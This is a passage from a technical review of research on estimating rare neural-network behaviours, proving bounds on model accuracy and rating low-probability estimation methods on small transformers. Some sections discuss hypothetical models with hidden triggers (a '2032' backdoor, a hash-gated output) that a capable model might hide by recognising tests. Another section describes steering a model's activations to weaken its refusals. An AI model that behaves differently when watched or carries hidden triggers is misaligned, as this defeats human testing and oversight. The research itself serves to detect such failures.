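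Kuang and Lin also construct cases where propagation fails. Suppose that m neurons all copy the same standard Gaussian input and the network outputs their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. A method that treats the neurons as independent gives a variance of 1/m, so its error grows as the network gets wider. Covariance propagation gets this case right, but not the following one. Suppose that a neuron takes only the values 0 and 2, with equal probability, and that the network outputs 1, indicating a failure, if the neuron exceeds 3, and 0 otherwise. The output is always 0. Covariance propagation approximates the neuron by a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both 1. This Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%, so the method would give a failure rate of 2.3% instead of 0.

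The presumption of independence can also lead to underestimates of the probability of rare events. Christiano and colleagues consider 15 billiard balls that start in the left half of a frictionless table, and estimate the probability that most of them are in the left half after 20 seconds. An exact calculation would track 60 numbers, the positions and velocities of all the balls. Treating the balls as independent reduces this to the four numbers for a single ball, and gives a probability extremely close to 50%, with a bias to the left that shrinks exponentially over time. But the balls might all start out moving so nearly parallel to the centre line that they do not collide or cross it within time t. The probability of this falls only as 1/t¹⁵, so it accounts for most of the bias when t is large. The estimate of 50% is still good, but the independence assumption underestimates the tiny difference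 from 50% by a factor that grows with time.

### Deduction-projection estimators

*Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), a Harvard undergraduate thesis written mostly at ARC, describes methods of this type in a common form. The user chooses a family of simple distributions. The estimator starts from the input distribution and repeats two steps for each layer. The deduction step computes exactly how the layer changes the current distribution. The result is usually too complicated to describe, so the projection step replaces it with the closest member of the simple family. The estimate is the mean of the distribution after the last layer, and it would be exact without the projection steps.

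In covariance propagation, the family consists of all Gaussians, and "closest" means the smallest KL divergence. The closest Gaussian turns out to be the one with the same mean and covariance. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A and adds a vector b, a mean μ becomes Aμ + b and a covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. For a ReLU neuron whose input has mean μ and standard deviation s, the new mean is

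μΦ(μ/s) + sφ(μ/s),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x. With μ = 0 this is the s/√(2π) of the worked example.

The other methods in this section differ only in the family of distributions they use. The gate-by-gate calculation for circuits uses independent bits, and passing means and variances uses Gaussians with independent coordinates. The correction for the spike at zero used a slightly larger family, in which a distribution can be part Gaussian and part exactly zero. A larger family loses less at each projection but takes more computation. Covariance propagation is already fairly demanding, because computing AΣAᵀ for a layer of n neurons requires two products of n-by-n matrices. These take about as much computation as 2n runs of the layer, or roughly 500 runs for the contest network described earlier.

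Wu gives a simple example where this is worthwhile. A network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard Gaussian x gives a positive output on about one input in 10²³. No feasible number of samples would distinguish it from a network that always outputs zero, but the formula above immediately gives the exact mean because the input to the ReLU is Gaussian. After several layers, the input usually isn't Gaussian, and Wu notes that there is often no provable bound on the resulting error.

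Wu's estimators also do not take arguments as a separate input. The choice of family determines which relations they can represent, so Wu regards each as a general estimator with a fixed set of arguments built in.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

Christiano, Neyman and Xu aimed for one estimator that could handle any quantity and any valid argument. They list six properties it should have. It should estimate a constant as that constant, and aX + bY as a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y. A proof that Y is at least zero should convert into an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above zero, whatever other arguments the estimator is given. Irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. Finally, the estimator should follow the presumption of independence.

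These conditions rule out some natural estimators, such as one that always returns the midpoint of a quantity's proven range. Let A and B be bits about which nobody can prove anything. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) each lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives 1/2 for each. Exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so their sum is always 1, but the four estimates add up to 2.

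The researchers knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt follows selected correlations through a circuit, including higher-order ones called cumulants, but it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. Two of the properties are also not stated precisely, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it gives a reason to think that two quantities are related.

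Sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator, since a list of sampled outputs can serve as an argument. ARC is mainly interested in estimators that do not generalise from samples, and in later work it calls these mechanistic estimators. Wu illustrates the difference with a circuit that has n input bits and whose average output is estimated as 1/2 by default. If an argument consists of the outputs on 100 inputs, a mechanistic estimator corrects those 100 terms of the average and leaves the other 2ⁿ − 100 at 1/2. When n is large, the estimate hardly changes even if all 100 outputs are 1.

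### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a further requirement that an estimator's errors should not be predictable from its output. The idea comes from Bayesian probability, in which a person's estimate today should equal the average of their possible estimates tomorrow, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they expect tomorrow's evidence to raise their estimate, they should raise it today.

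The most direct version is called iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 once the digit of √101 is known. The estimator should then also give 90.5 when estimating what its estimate will be once the digit of √102 is also known. The next digit will probably change the estimate, but not in a predictable direction.

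A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's error on Y have no expected correlation with its estimate of any other quantity X, provided that the estimate of X uses only arguments in Π. If there were such a correlation, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

These conditions have two problems. An estimator might use a trick to satisfy iterated estimation, checking whether the quantity is one of its own estimates and, if so, returning the required answer. The conditions are also hard to use when searching for a good estimator, because even the simplest case requires applying the unknown algorithm to its own code.

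They therefore tried a more concrete condition called accuracy, which concerns average errors over a distribution of similar problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y))X is zero. With X = 1, this means f is right on average. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and f(Y) = 3c₂. The error is 2c₁, which averages zero, so f is right on average. But the error times c₁ averages 2, so f is not accurate with respect to c₁. An estimator is accurate with respect to X when adding a multiple of X cannot reduce its mean squared error. Linear regression has this property, which suggests combining arguments by using regression to find the best weights for their estimates.

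One test was to estimate the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean zero. To calculate this average exactly, one takes every way of dividing the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results. There are three pairings for four variables and about 650 million for twenty. An argument here computes part of the sum, and a compact formula can cover an enormous number of pairings. Combining two partial sums by regression requires counting the pairings they share. The researchers proved that this is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. They conjecture that other exact ways of combining the partial sums are also intractable. An approximate method works when the partial sums are not too similar, but its running time can grow exponentially when they nearly coincide.

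The other test used the permanent of a matrix, which for a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad + bc. The presumption of independence gives three simple estimates, based on the row sums, the column sums and the sum of all entries. For matrices with standard Gaussian entries, regression combines them in the 2-by-2 case as

(a + b)(c + d)/2 + (a + c)(b + d)/2 − (a + b + c + d)²/8 + 1/2.

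When a = 3 and b = c = d = 0.1, the permanent is 0.31, and the row and column estimates are both exactly 0.31. The combined estimate is 0.31 + 0.31 − 1.36 + 0.5 = −0.24, but a matrix of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent. Regression minimizes the average squared error over all the random matrices, which does not rule out absurd estimates for individual ones. A natural way to combine the estimates by multiplication avoids negative answers here, but it does not satisfy the accuracy condition.

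Christiano and colleagues concluded from these two tests that accuracy is probably the wrong way to formalise unpredictable errors, but left open what the right way would be. The evidence against accuracy is strong but not conclusive, because the hardness proof covers only exact linear combinations and the broader claim is a conjecture. The result sets back the search for a universal estimator but matters less for covariance propagation, which needs no general rule for combining arguments. Wu treats the universal estimator as an aspiration and works with specific estimators.

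### Misleading selections of true arguments

If an estimator responds to arguments, whoever selects the arguments can influence the estimate. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Presenting only those nine calculations moves the estimate from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, while presenting only the other eleven moves it to 58.5. Every calculation is correct, but the true sum is 78. Wu accepts that selected arguments might lead an estimator to arbitrary wrong answers. Similarly, tracking only the positive covariances between neurons in a network would overestimate the variance of their sum.

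The 2022 paper's first reply is that no estimator can become more accurate with every argument. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The default estimate of A + B + C is 0, and a proof that A = 1 raises it to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the estimate worse. This happens a quarter of the time, but the proof still reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 2. Valid arguments therefore improve estimates on average if nobody selects them for their effect on the estimate.

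This does not help against someone who does select the arguments, so Christiano and colleagues also ask for a kind of stability. When a large revision would greatly surprise mathematicians, as with the number of twin primes, there should be an argument that keeps the estimate close to the accepted value whatever other arguments accompany it. In the square-root example, the complete set of twenty calculations has this effect. They suggest testing proposed estimators on many such cases, including some the designers have not seen. No existing estimator is known to have this stability. Christiano and colleagues also concede that in some cases selected arguments can keep an estimate from settling on a reasonable value in any finite time.

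Choosing the family of distributions in advance, as in Wu's estimators, gives more practical protection. Covariance propagation includes every covariance in a layer, so a researcher can't leave out the inconvenient ones. They could still try several families and report the one that gives the answer they prefer. Sampling avoids this problem by drawing inputs at random, and it can reveal a badly chosen family if the behaviour is common enough to measure.

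## Estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods based on the presumption of independence with methods that search for failures. They used trained language models small enough for the correct probabilities to be found by brute-force sampling. The task, which they call low probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property over a formally specified input distribution, when the property is too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

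### The task

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. In this experiment the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. An input has the property if the model outputs one particular target token, such as "tree".

The models are transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, with one, two and four layers. They were trained on web text and Python code, have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and pass vectors of 512 numbers between layers. The eight input distributions produce sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently. One distribution produces random hexadecimal characters, another English words weighted by frequency, and a third Python tokens ending in a colon. The sequences are mostly nonsense, but the probability of each is known exactly. Wu and Hilton developed their methods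 on four of the distributions, then tested them unchanged on the other four and got similar results.

To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then randomly chose up to 256 target tokens from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. In a plain random sample of that size, the most common targets would appear 0.66 times on average and the rarest 0.00007 times.

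### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Because squared error barely registers mistakes about very small probabilities, as explained earlier, Wu and Hilton instead used the Itakura–Saito loss,

r − ln r − 1,

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio, so a tenfold error costs the same at every level of rarity. Underestimates cost more than overestimates: 6.7 against 1.4 for a factor of ten, and 94 against 3.6 for a factor of a hundred. Someone unsure of the true probability gets the lowest expected loss by reporting the average of the values they consider possible, so the loss does not reward deliberate exaggeration.

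However, several of the methods often return an estimate of exactly zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss. The constant b turns a zero into a small positive number. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token with a correction fitted on the other tokens. But the fit still uses true probabilities, which a tester would not normally have.

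### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and counts each input that produces the target as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1. The expected value of this count equals the original probability, as long as q can produce every input that triggers the target.

Suppose that a model outputs the target only when three particular tokens fill the last three positions, and that each has a 1% chance of appearing there. The probability is one in a million, so plain sampling needs 100 million runs for a relative error of 10%. If the inputs instead come from a distribution that gives each of the three tokens a 50% chance, one in eight produces the target. The estimate weights each of these by (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶, so its average is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, the correct probability. About 700 runs then give the same 10% error.

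The method is less reliable if q misses some of the triggers. Suppose a second set of three tokens, as likely as the first under the original distribution, also produces the target. If q roughly halves the probability of each of these tokens, 700 runs will almost certainly miss the combination and give an estimate of 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶, with no sign that anything is wrong. If the combination did turn up once, it would count as 7.8 and raise the estimate to about 1%, thousands of times too high. Hilton (2025) describes the same trade-off in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research. The new distribution has to make triggering inputs more common without concentrating on a small subset of them.

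The first of Wu and Hilton's two versions, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), still draws every token independently but changes the probabilities. For each position i and token x, it uses

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T).

The score sᵢ(x) is a linear estimate, based on the model's gradient, of how much placing x at position i would raise the target's logit. The temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the new distribution. With T = 1, if one token's score is 3 points higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by about 20. The scores are averages over the new distribution, which depends on the scores, so ITGIS starts from the original distribution and alternates between improving the scores and the distribution over 256 batches of 256 inputs. The final estimate is the average over all batches.

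ITGIS works poorly when tokens matter in combination, for example when the target's logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same. The second version, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), weights whole inputs instead, with q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. This distribution can't be sampled directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through inputs. At each step it picks a random position and uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, a technique borrowed from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks. It then accepts or rejects the replacement using a rule that ensures the walk visits inputs in proportion to q(x) in the long run.

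After discarding the early steps, MHIS gives each visited input the weight exp(−M(x)/T), which undoes the preference for high logits. The estimate is the total weight of the inputs that produced the target, divided by the total weight of all visited inputs.

### Activation extrapolation

Both versions of importance sampling return zero unless they find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton also tried a method they call activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or logits on ordinary inputs and calculates the probability of the target from the fit.

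The simple version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, the mean is six standard deviations below zero, where the target would have the highest logit, so the Gaussian gives the target a probability of about 10⁻⁹. Small errors matter a great deal this far into the tail, and increasing the standard deviation by 10% would multiply the estimate by 25. Wu and Hilton used a slightly different formula with fitted constants, but the principle is the same.

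Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the distribution. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs. For each one, record the 512 activations just before the last matrix, which converts them into logits.
2. Transform these vectors so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. This is known as whitening.
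3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the target's logit the highest, and call its direction d. If the activations were Gaussian, this vector would be the likeliest way of producing the target.
4. Split each whitened vector into a part a along d and a remainder b at right angles to it. Because of the whitening, a and b are uncorrelated.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² or about 4.3 billion synthetic vectors, and return the fraction that produce the target.

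QLD can count the combinations that produce the target without trying each one. The model outputs the target when its logit exceeds every other logit, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality. For a given b, the values of a that satisfy all of them therefore form a single interval. QLD sorts the values of a, then counts how many lie in the interval by looking up its two ends. Nearly all the computation goes into the original 65,536 runs.

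Suppose, for example, that b is a single number and four runs give the pairs (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) for a and b. If the target requires a + b to be above 3, none of the runs produces it. But one of the 16 combinations, a = 2 with b = 2, does, so QLD returns 1/16. This is a good estimate if a and b are independent. They are uncorrelated here, but one of them is zero in every run. If that always holds, the target never occurs and the estimate is much too high.

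The benefit also depends on how evenly a and b contribute. Wu and Hilton consider the case where both are standard Gaussians. If the target depends on their sum, QLD needs about 1/√p runs to detect a probability p, or 10,000 for p = 10⁻⁸. At that probability, it needs about 28,000 runs if b counts twice as much as a. If only a matters, it needs 100 million, the same as plain sampling.

According to Hilton, the team arrived at QLD by modelling the logits as Gaussian. The Gaussian fitted the tails badly, and most of the benefit came from splitting the activations into two parts. Wu bases both extrapolation methods on simplified deduction-projection estimators, but neither is fully mechanistic, because both start from sampled activations.

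### Which methods did best

Wu and Hilton used the best constant guess to represent plain sampling, because a plain sample of 65,536 would nearly always give an estimate of zero. The table shows the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight distributions. The last column shows the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from the average squared error of their logarithms. Wu and Hilton fitted a separate correction for this second error measure.

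| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, QLD came next, and GLD barely improved on a constant estimate. None of the methods was accurate. Even MHIS was typically wrong by a factor of five on the largest model, despite a correction based on the true probabilities.

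ITGIS and QLD did worse as models gained layers, while MHIS did not. Wu and Hilton think larger models are harder to approximate by linear functions and depend more on combinations of tokens. The methods' ranking also varied between distributions. On prompts following the pattern "A for American R for Return", MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on the four-layer model, compared with 2.30 for ITGIS. On Spanish text, QLD beat MHIS at all three sizes.

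QLD improved with many more samples, but it levelled off below importance sampling's performance. An uneven split between a and b would stop causing error with enough samples, so Wu and Hilton conclude that the remaining error comes from treating a and b as independent.

The methods have the same budget per target, but importance sampling uses more runs in total. QLD uses one set of 65,536 runs for all 256 targets, whereas importance sampling needs a new set for each, or about 17 million runs, plus gradient calculations. Plain sampling can also share its runs across targets. In 17 million runs, a token with a probability of one in a million would appear about 17 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 24%. So importance sampling has a clear advantage for a tester worried about one specific output, but with hundreds of targets its advantage is smaller, and it has none for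 the more common ones.

### The benchmark without the correction

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ran the same benchmark but scored the raw estimates, objecting that the fitted correction requires the true probabilities of similar tokens. Without the correction, ITGIS and MHIS often give zero for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that wrongly rejected some vectors close to the boundary, and QLD improved. Wu and Hilton had noticed minor bugs in that part of the code but did not expect them to affect the results. QLD can therefore probably do better than Wu and Hilton's published losses suggest.

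Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, which applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 sampled activation vectors and moves 2,000 vectors towards the region where the target has the highest logit. Each round keeps the 40% of vectors with the smallest gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. Reaching a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

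Their loss function adds a small constant to keep the penalty for an estimate of zero finite, and has a setting that controls how much more heavily it penalises underestimates than overestimates. The first three columns below use a setting that penalises the two almost equally, giving a loss of about 3 for a tenfold error in either direction. The last column uses a setting that makes the function close to the Itakura–Saito loss.

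| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 4 layers, underestimates cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 4,547 |

This reverses the original ranking, putting both activation methods ahead of importance sampling. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it does best when underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. GA-AMLS is less biased, but its estimates are sometimes far too low.

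The corrected scores measure how much information the estimates contain about which tokens are rarer, and importance sampling does best on them. The raw scores measure whether a tester could rely on the estimates without correcting them, which is closer to how someone would use them. But the size of importance sampling's penalty depends on the constant chosen for estimates of zero, and a tester who found no triggering input would be unlikely to conclude that the probability was exactly zero.

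The comparison between QLD and GA-AMLS is less certain. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the ground-truth estimate of its probability has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens seen fewer than 20 times, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat QLD on the evenly balanced loss, particularly on the two-layer model.

GA-AMLS also depends heavily on the fitted distribution. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, a Gaussian fit gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for 11 tokens, while the heavy-tailed fit did so for one. Some of the activation vectors GA-AMLS reaches may not correspond to any possible input, which is also a problem for QLD.

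GA-AMLS also takes a lot of computation. One estimate uses around 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which is 800 to 1,000 times as many as QLD and equivalent to about 8 million runs of the two-layer model. Estimating the probabilities of 256 tokens would take as much computation as 2 billion plain runs, nearly half the number used to measure the true probabilities. Those 2 billion runs could be used for every token at once, and would measure a probability of 10⁻⁷ to within about 7%. GA-AMLS therefore makes sense only for a few very rare targets.

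### Larger models and natural text

Wu and Hilton's inputs are strings of unrelated tokens, and a developer could block any single token that caused concern. They point out that the definition of the task covers more realistic cases, such as estimating the probability that a second model, asked whether the first model's code contains bugs, answers yes. Their methods would need changes to handle inputs whose tokens depend on each other, such as ordinary sentences.

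The importance sampling of Angell and colleagues, described earlier, does work on natural requests and on models with billions of weights. But it addresses a different problem, in which the request is fixed and the randomness lies in the model's reply. The researchers make harmful replies more common by adding to the model's activations a vector that weakens its tendency to refuse. To limit the resulting distortion, they mix the altered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, so that no single token can receive an enormous weight. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that later tokens need no reweighting.

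The accuracy check covers only requests for which 10,000 plain replies included at least one harmful one, so it gives little evidence about probabilities far below one in 10,000. Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm those. The results are good evidence that importance sampling scales to larger models when researchers know how to make the bad behaviour more common, but they do not show that it can find an unknown rare input.

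### Triggers that search cannot find

Despite their results, Wu and Hilton remain more interested in activation extrapolation and similar methods, mainly because they think some triggers may be impossible to find by search. Hilton imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on news articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and recognise the test.

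Cryptographic hash functions give a cleaner example. SHA-256 turns any input into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an input with a chosen hash. Suppose that a model outputs the target only if the hash of its input starts with 100 zeros. Changing one token scrambles the whole hash, so importance sampling can't approach such an input in small steps. It would do no better than random sampling and would return zero. The presumption of independence immediately gives an estimate of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

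For the 2032 model, Hilton hopes that an estimator could find the relevant branch inside the network. It might identify three neurons that each check one detail of the input, and detect that the bad behaviour follows when all three are active, without determining what would activate any of them. It could then multiply the neurons' probabilities of being active, as in the earlier three-conditions example. Testers would still need an input distribution in which the trigger has some chance of occurring. Hilton suggests randomising the details they cannot fake convincingly, such as the name of the president.

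Developers could also use such an estimate in training, by adjusting the weights to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which finds bad inputs and trains the model on them. An estimate based on activations would not need an example of a bad input, so training with it might reduce failures that no search has found.

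However, Wu and Hilton did not test this argument on a model with a cryptographic or otherwise hidden trigger. They chose only targets that at least one of 4.3 billion random inputs had produced. The hash example shows that search can fail in principle, but not that trained models contain triggers of this kind.

Like tail extrapolation, QLD would probably miss such a trigger because its sampled inputs would contain no trace of it. GLD and GA-AMLS have the same weakness, since they also get information about the earlier layers only from sampled activations. Hilton says the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. He acknowledges that ARC has not shown such methods beating sampling on realistic transformers, where an estimator would have to find and use all the structure that training has created.

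## Proving a lower bound on accuracy from an explanation of the network

The estimates in the last two sections come without the guarantee that a proof would give. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten such proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. The explanation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the practice of working out from trained weights which algorithm a network carries out. ARC funded the project.

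### Networks that pick out the largest number

The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Each network is a one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 sequences, or 2.3% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all inputs was 99.92%.

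Every proof has two parts. One is a theorem that a particular program never returns a number above the true accuracy, whatever weights it receives. The other is the record of running that program on one network's weights. The record is far longer than the theorem, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the FLOPs the program uses. A program that always returns 0% meets the theorem's condition without any computation. Brute force, which runs the network on every input, returns the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs (1.4 × 10¹⁴) by their estimate.

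To find something in between, they first worked out what each part of the weights does. The attention part gives each of the four numbers a score s, and a number's share of the attention is eˢ divided by the sum of eˢ over all four. The copying part adds a list of 64 logits for each number, scaled by that number's share. A direct part adds logits that depend only on the last number in the sequence. The network outputs the number with the highest total logit.

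In the trained networks, the attention score rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by one, almost regardless of the order of the sequence. A number therefore gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. The copying part then raises the logit of the number that gets the most attention. Numbers above about 6 add more to their own logit than to any other. The direct part contributes little to the logits.

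With these averages, 30 gets nearly all the attention in the sequence 30, 20, 12, 7. It gets only 53% in the sequence 30, 29, 29, 29, so small effects elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

### Checking three numbers instead of four

One of the shorter proofs checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For example, if the network is right on both (30, 12, 12, 7) and (30, 25, 25, 7), it must also be right on (30, 12, 25, 7).

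To see why, choose any wrong answer. Let v(t) be the lead over the right answer that the number t gives it through the copying part, and let w(t) = e^(s(t)). Leaving aside the effects of order, the attention and copying parts together give the wrong answer a lead of

L(x, y) = [w(30)v(30) + w(7)v(7) + w(x)v(x) + w(y)v(y)] / [w(30) + w(7) + w(x) + w(y)],

where x and y are the two middle numbers. Adding the numerators of L(12, 12) and L(25, 25) gives twice the numerator of L(12, 25), and the same holds for the denominators. L(12, 25) is therefore a weighted average of the other two and cannot exceed the larger of them. The direct part adds the same amount in all three cases, because all three sequences end in 7. So if the wrong answer trails in both simpler sequences, it also trails in the mixed one.

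The program goes through at most 64³, or about 262,000, choices of the three numbers, with a few cases for how often the third one appears. For each choice, it bounds the effect of order by separately taking the least favourable arrangement of the numbers and the position that contributes most to the wrong answer, even if the two never occur together. It counts sequences that pass this check as correct and all others as wrong.

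Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3% and takes about 34 million FLOPs. Nearly all of the missing 4.6 points come from sequences that the networks answer correctly but the program cannot certify.

The same proof works for longer sequences. With twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶ inputs, and brute force would take around 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average, in under two minutes. It guaranteed 94.1% for five numbers and 91.4% for ten. These tests, along with one on a wider range of numbers, covered another 604 networks. Their true accuracies were impractical to compute, so the researchers estimated them by importance sampling and got 99.5% or higher.

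Sampling is probably also more accurate for the same computation. A run that does each matrix multiplication once takes only about 25,000 FLOPs, so the cubic proof takes as much computation as roughly 1,300 such runs. (The estimate for brute force implies 8 million FLOPs per run, which would make the proof equivalent to only four runs.) Testing the network on 1,300 random sequences would typically measure an accuracy of 99.92% to within 0.1 points. The proof has a larger error, but its bound doesn't depend on a random sample (though it ignores rounding in computer arithmetic). The proof also identifies groups of inputs that the network answers correctly, which gives a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs.

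### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 shorter ones. The shorter ones avoid going through every combination of three numbers by grouping all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest and using the worst case in the group. The gap is usually between 1 and 5. Sequences with another number inside the gap automatically count as wrong, which affects about 6.9% of sequences in one network.

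Bounding several parts separately also loses accuracy, because their worst cases may contradict each other. For example, if one part of a network adds y to a margin and another subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10, the total is always 0. But the separate minimums are 0 and −10, so the bound is −10. The researchers reduce this loss by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before they take the minimums, which makes the bound in this example exactly 0.

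| Strategy | FLOPs | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| No loop over three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Main component of the attention scores, plus a bound on the rest | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the rest | 4 million | 28.4% |
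| Cheapest treatment of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |

The strategies that keep only a main component rely on the attention scores having a simple structure. The scores for all pairs of numbers form a 64-by-64 matrix, which can be nearly reproduced by multiplying each value in one list of 64 by each value in another. The singular value of this main component, which measures its size, is about 7,800, while that of the next is 13. For the same type of proof, guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher the closer a network's matrix came to having a single component. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks.

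*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes such proofs as a general test of explanations, in which a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. However, a loose bound can come from either a poor explanation or a crude inequality. The averaging step doubled the guaranteed accuracy mostly by improving the inequality.

### Small errors that add up

The matrix of attention scores is the product of four smaller matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the largest components of each and found that the remainders looked like noise. Multiplied together, the remainders change the difference between two numbers' raw scores by less than 1.85, while one step up in the number increases the raw score by about 7. (The network divides raw scores by √32, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 mentioned above.) The noise is therefore nearly harmless, but the shortest proofs save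 computation by not multiplying the matrices out, so they need a way to bound the noise that takes less computation.

| Method | Largest possible change in a score difference | In steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the last product | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Find the most each matrix can stretch a vector and multiply the four factors | 43 | 6 |
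| Bound every product, using the sizes of the entries | 97 | 14 |
| Take the root of each matrix's summed squares and multiply the four results | 2,732 | 390 |

The proof cannot establish that 30 gets more attention than 25 when the bound is 43, or even that 63 gets more than 0 when the bound is 2,732. Bounding every product by the sizes of the entries lowers the guaranteed accuracy in the earlier table from 67.5% to 31.6%.

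The bounds grow quickly because they ignore cancellation. Each entry in the product of two matrices can be a sum of 32 terms. If no term is larger than ε in magnitude and the signs are unrelated, the sum is typically no more than about √32 ε, or 5.7ε, but it can reach 32ε if all the signs agree. Over three successive multiplications, the gap between the typical and the worst case grows to a factor of about 180.

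A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it shows that the signs of the noise terms do not line up. The only way the researchers know to show this is to multiply out the matrices, and they suspect that there is often no short reason why the noise in a network cancels. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares this to a familiar problem in mathematics, which is that a lack of structure is often very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although treating the digits as random gives that answer. ARC concludes that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal.

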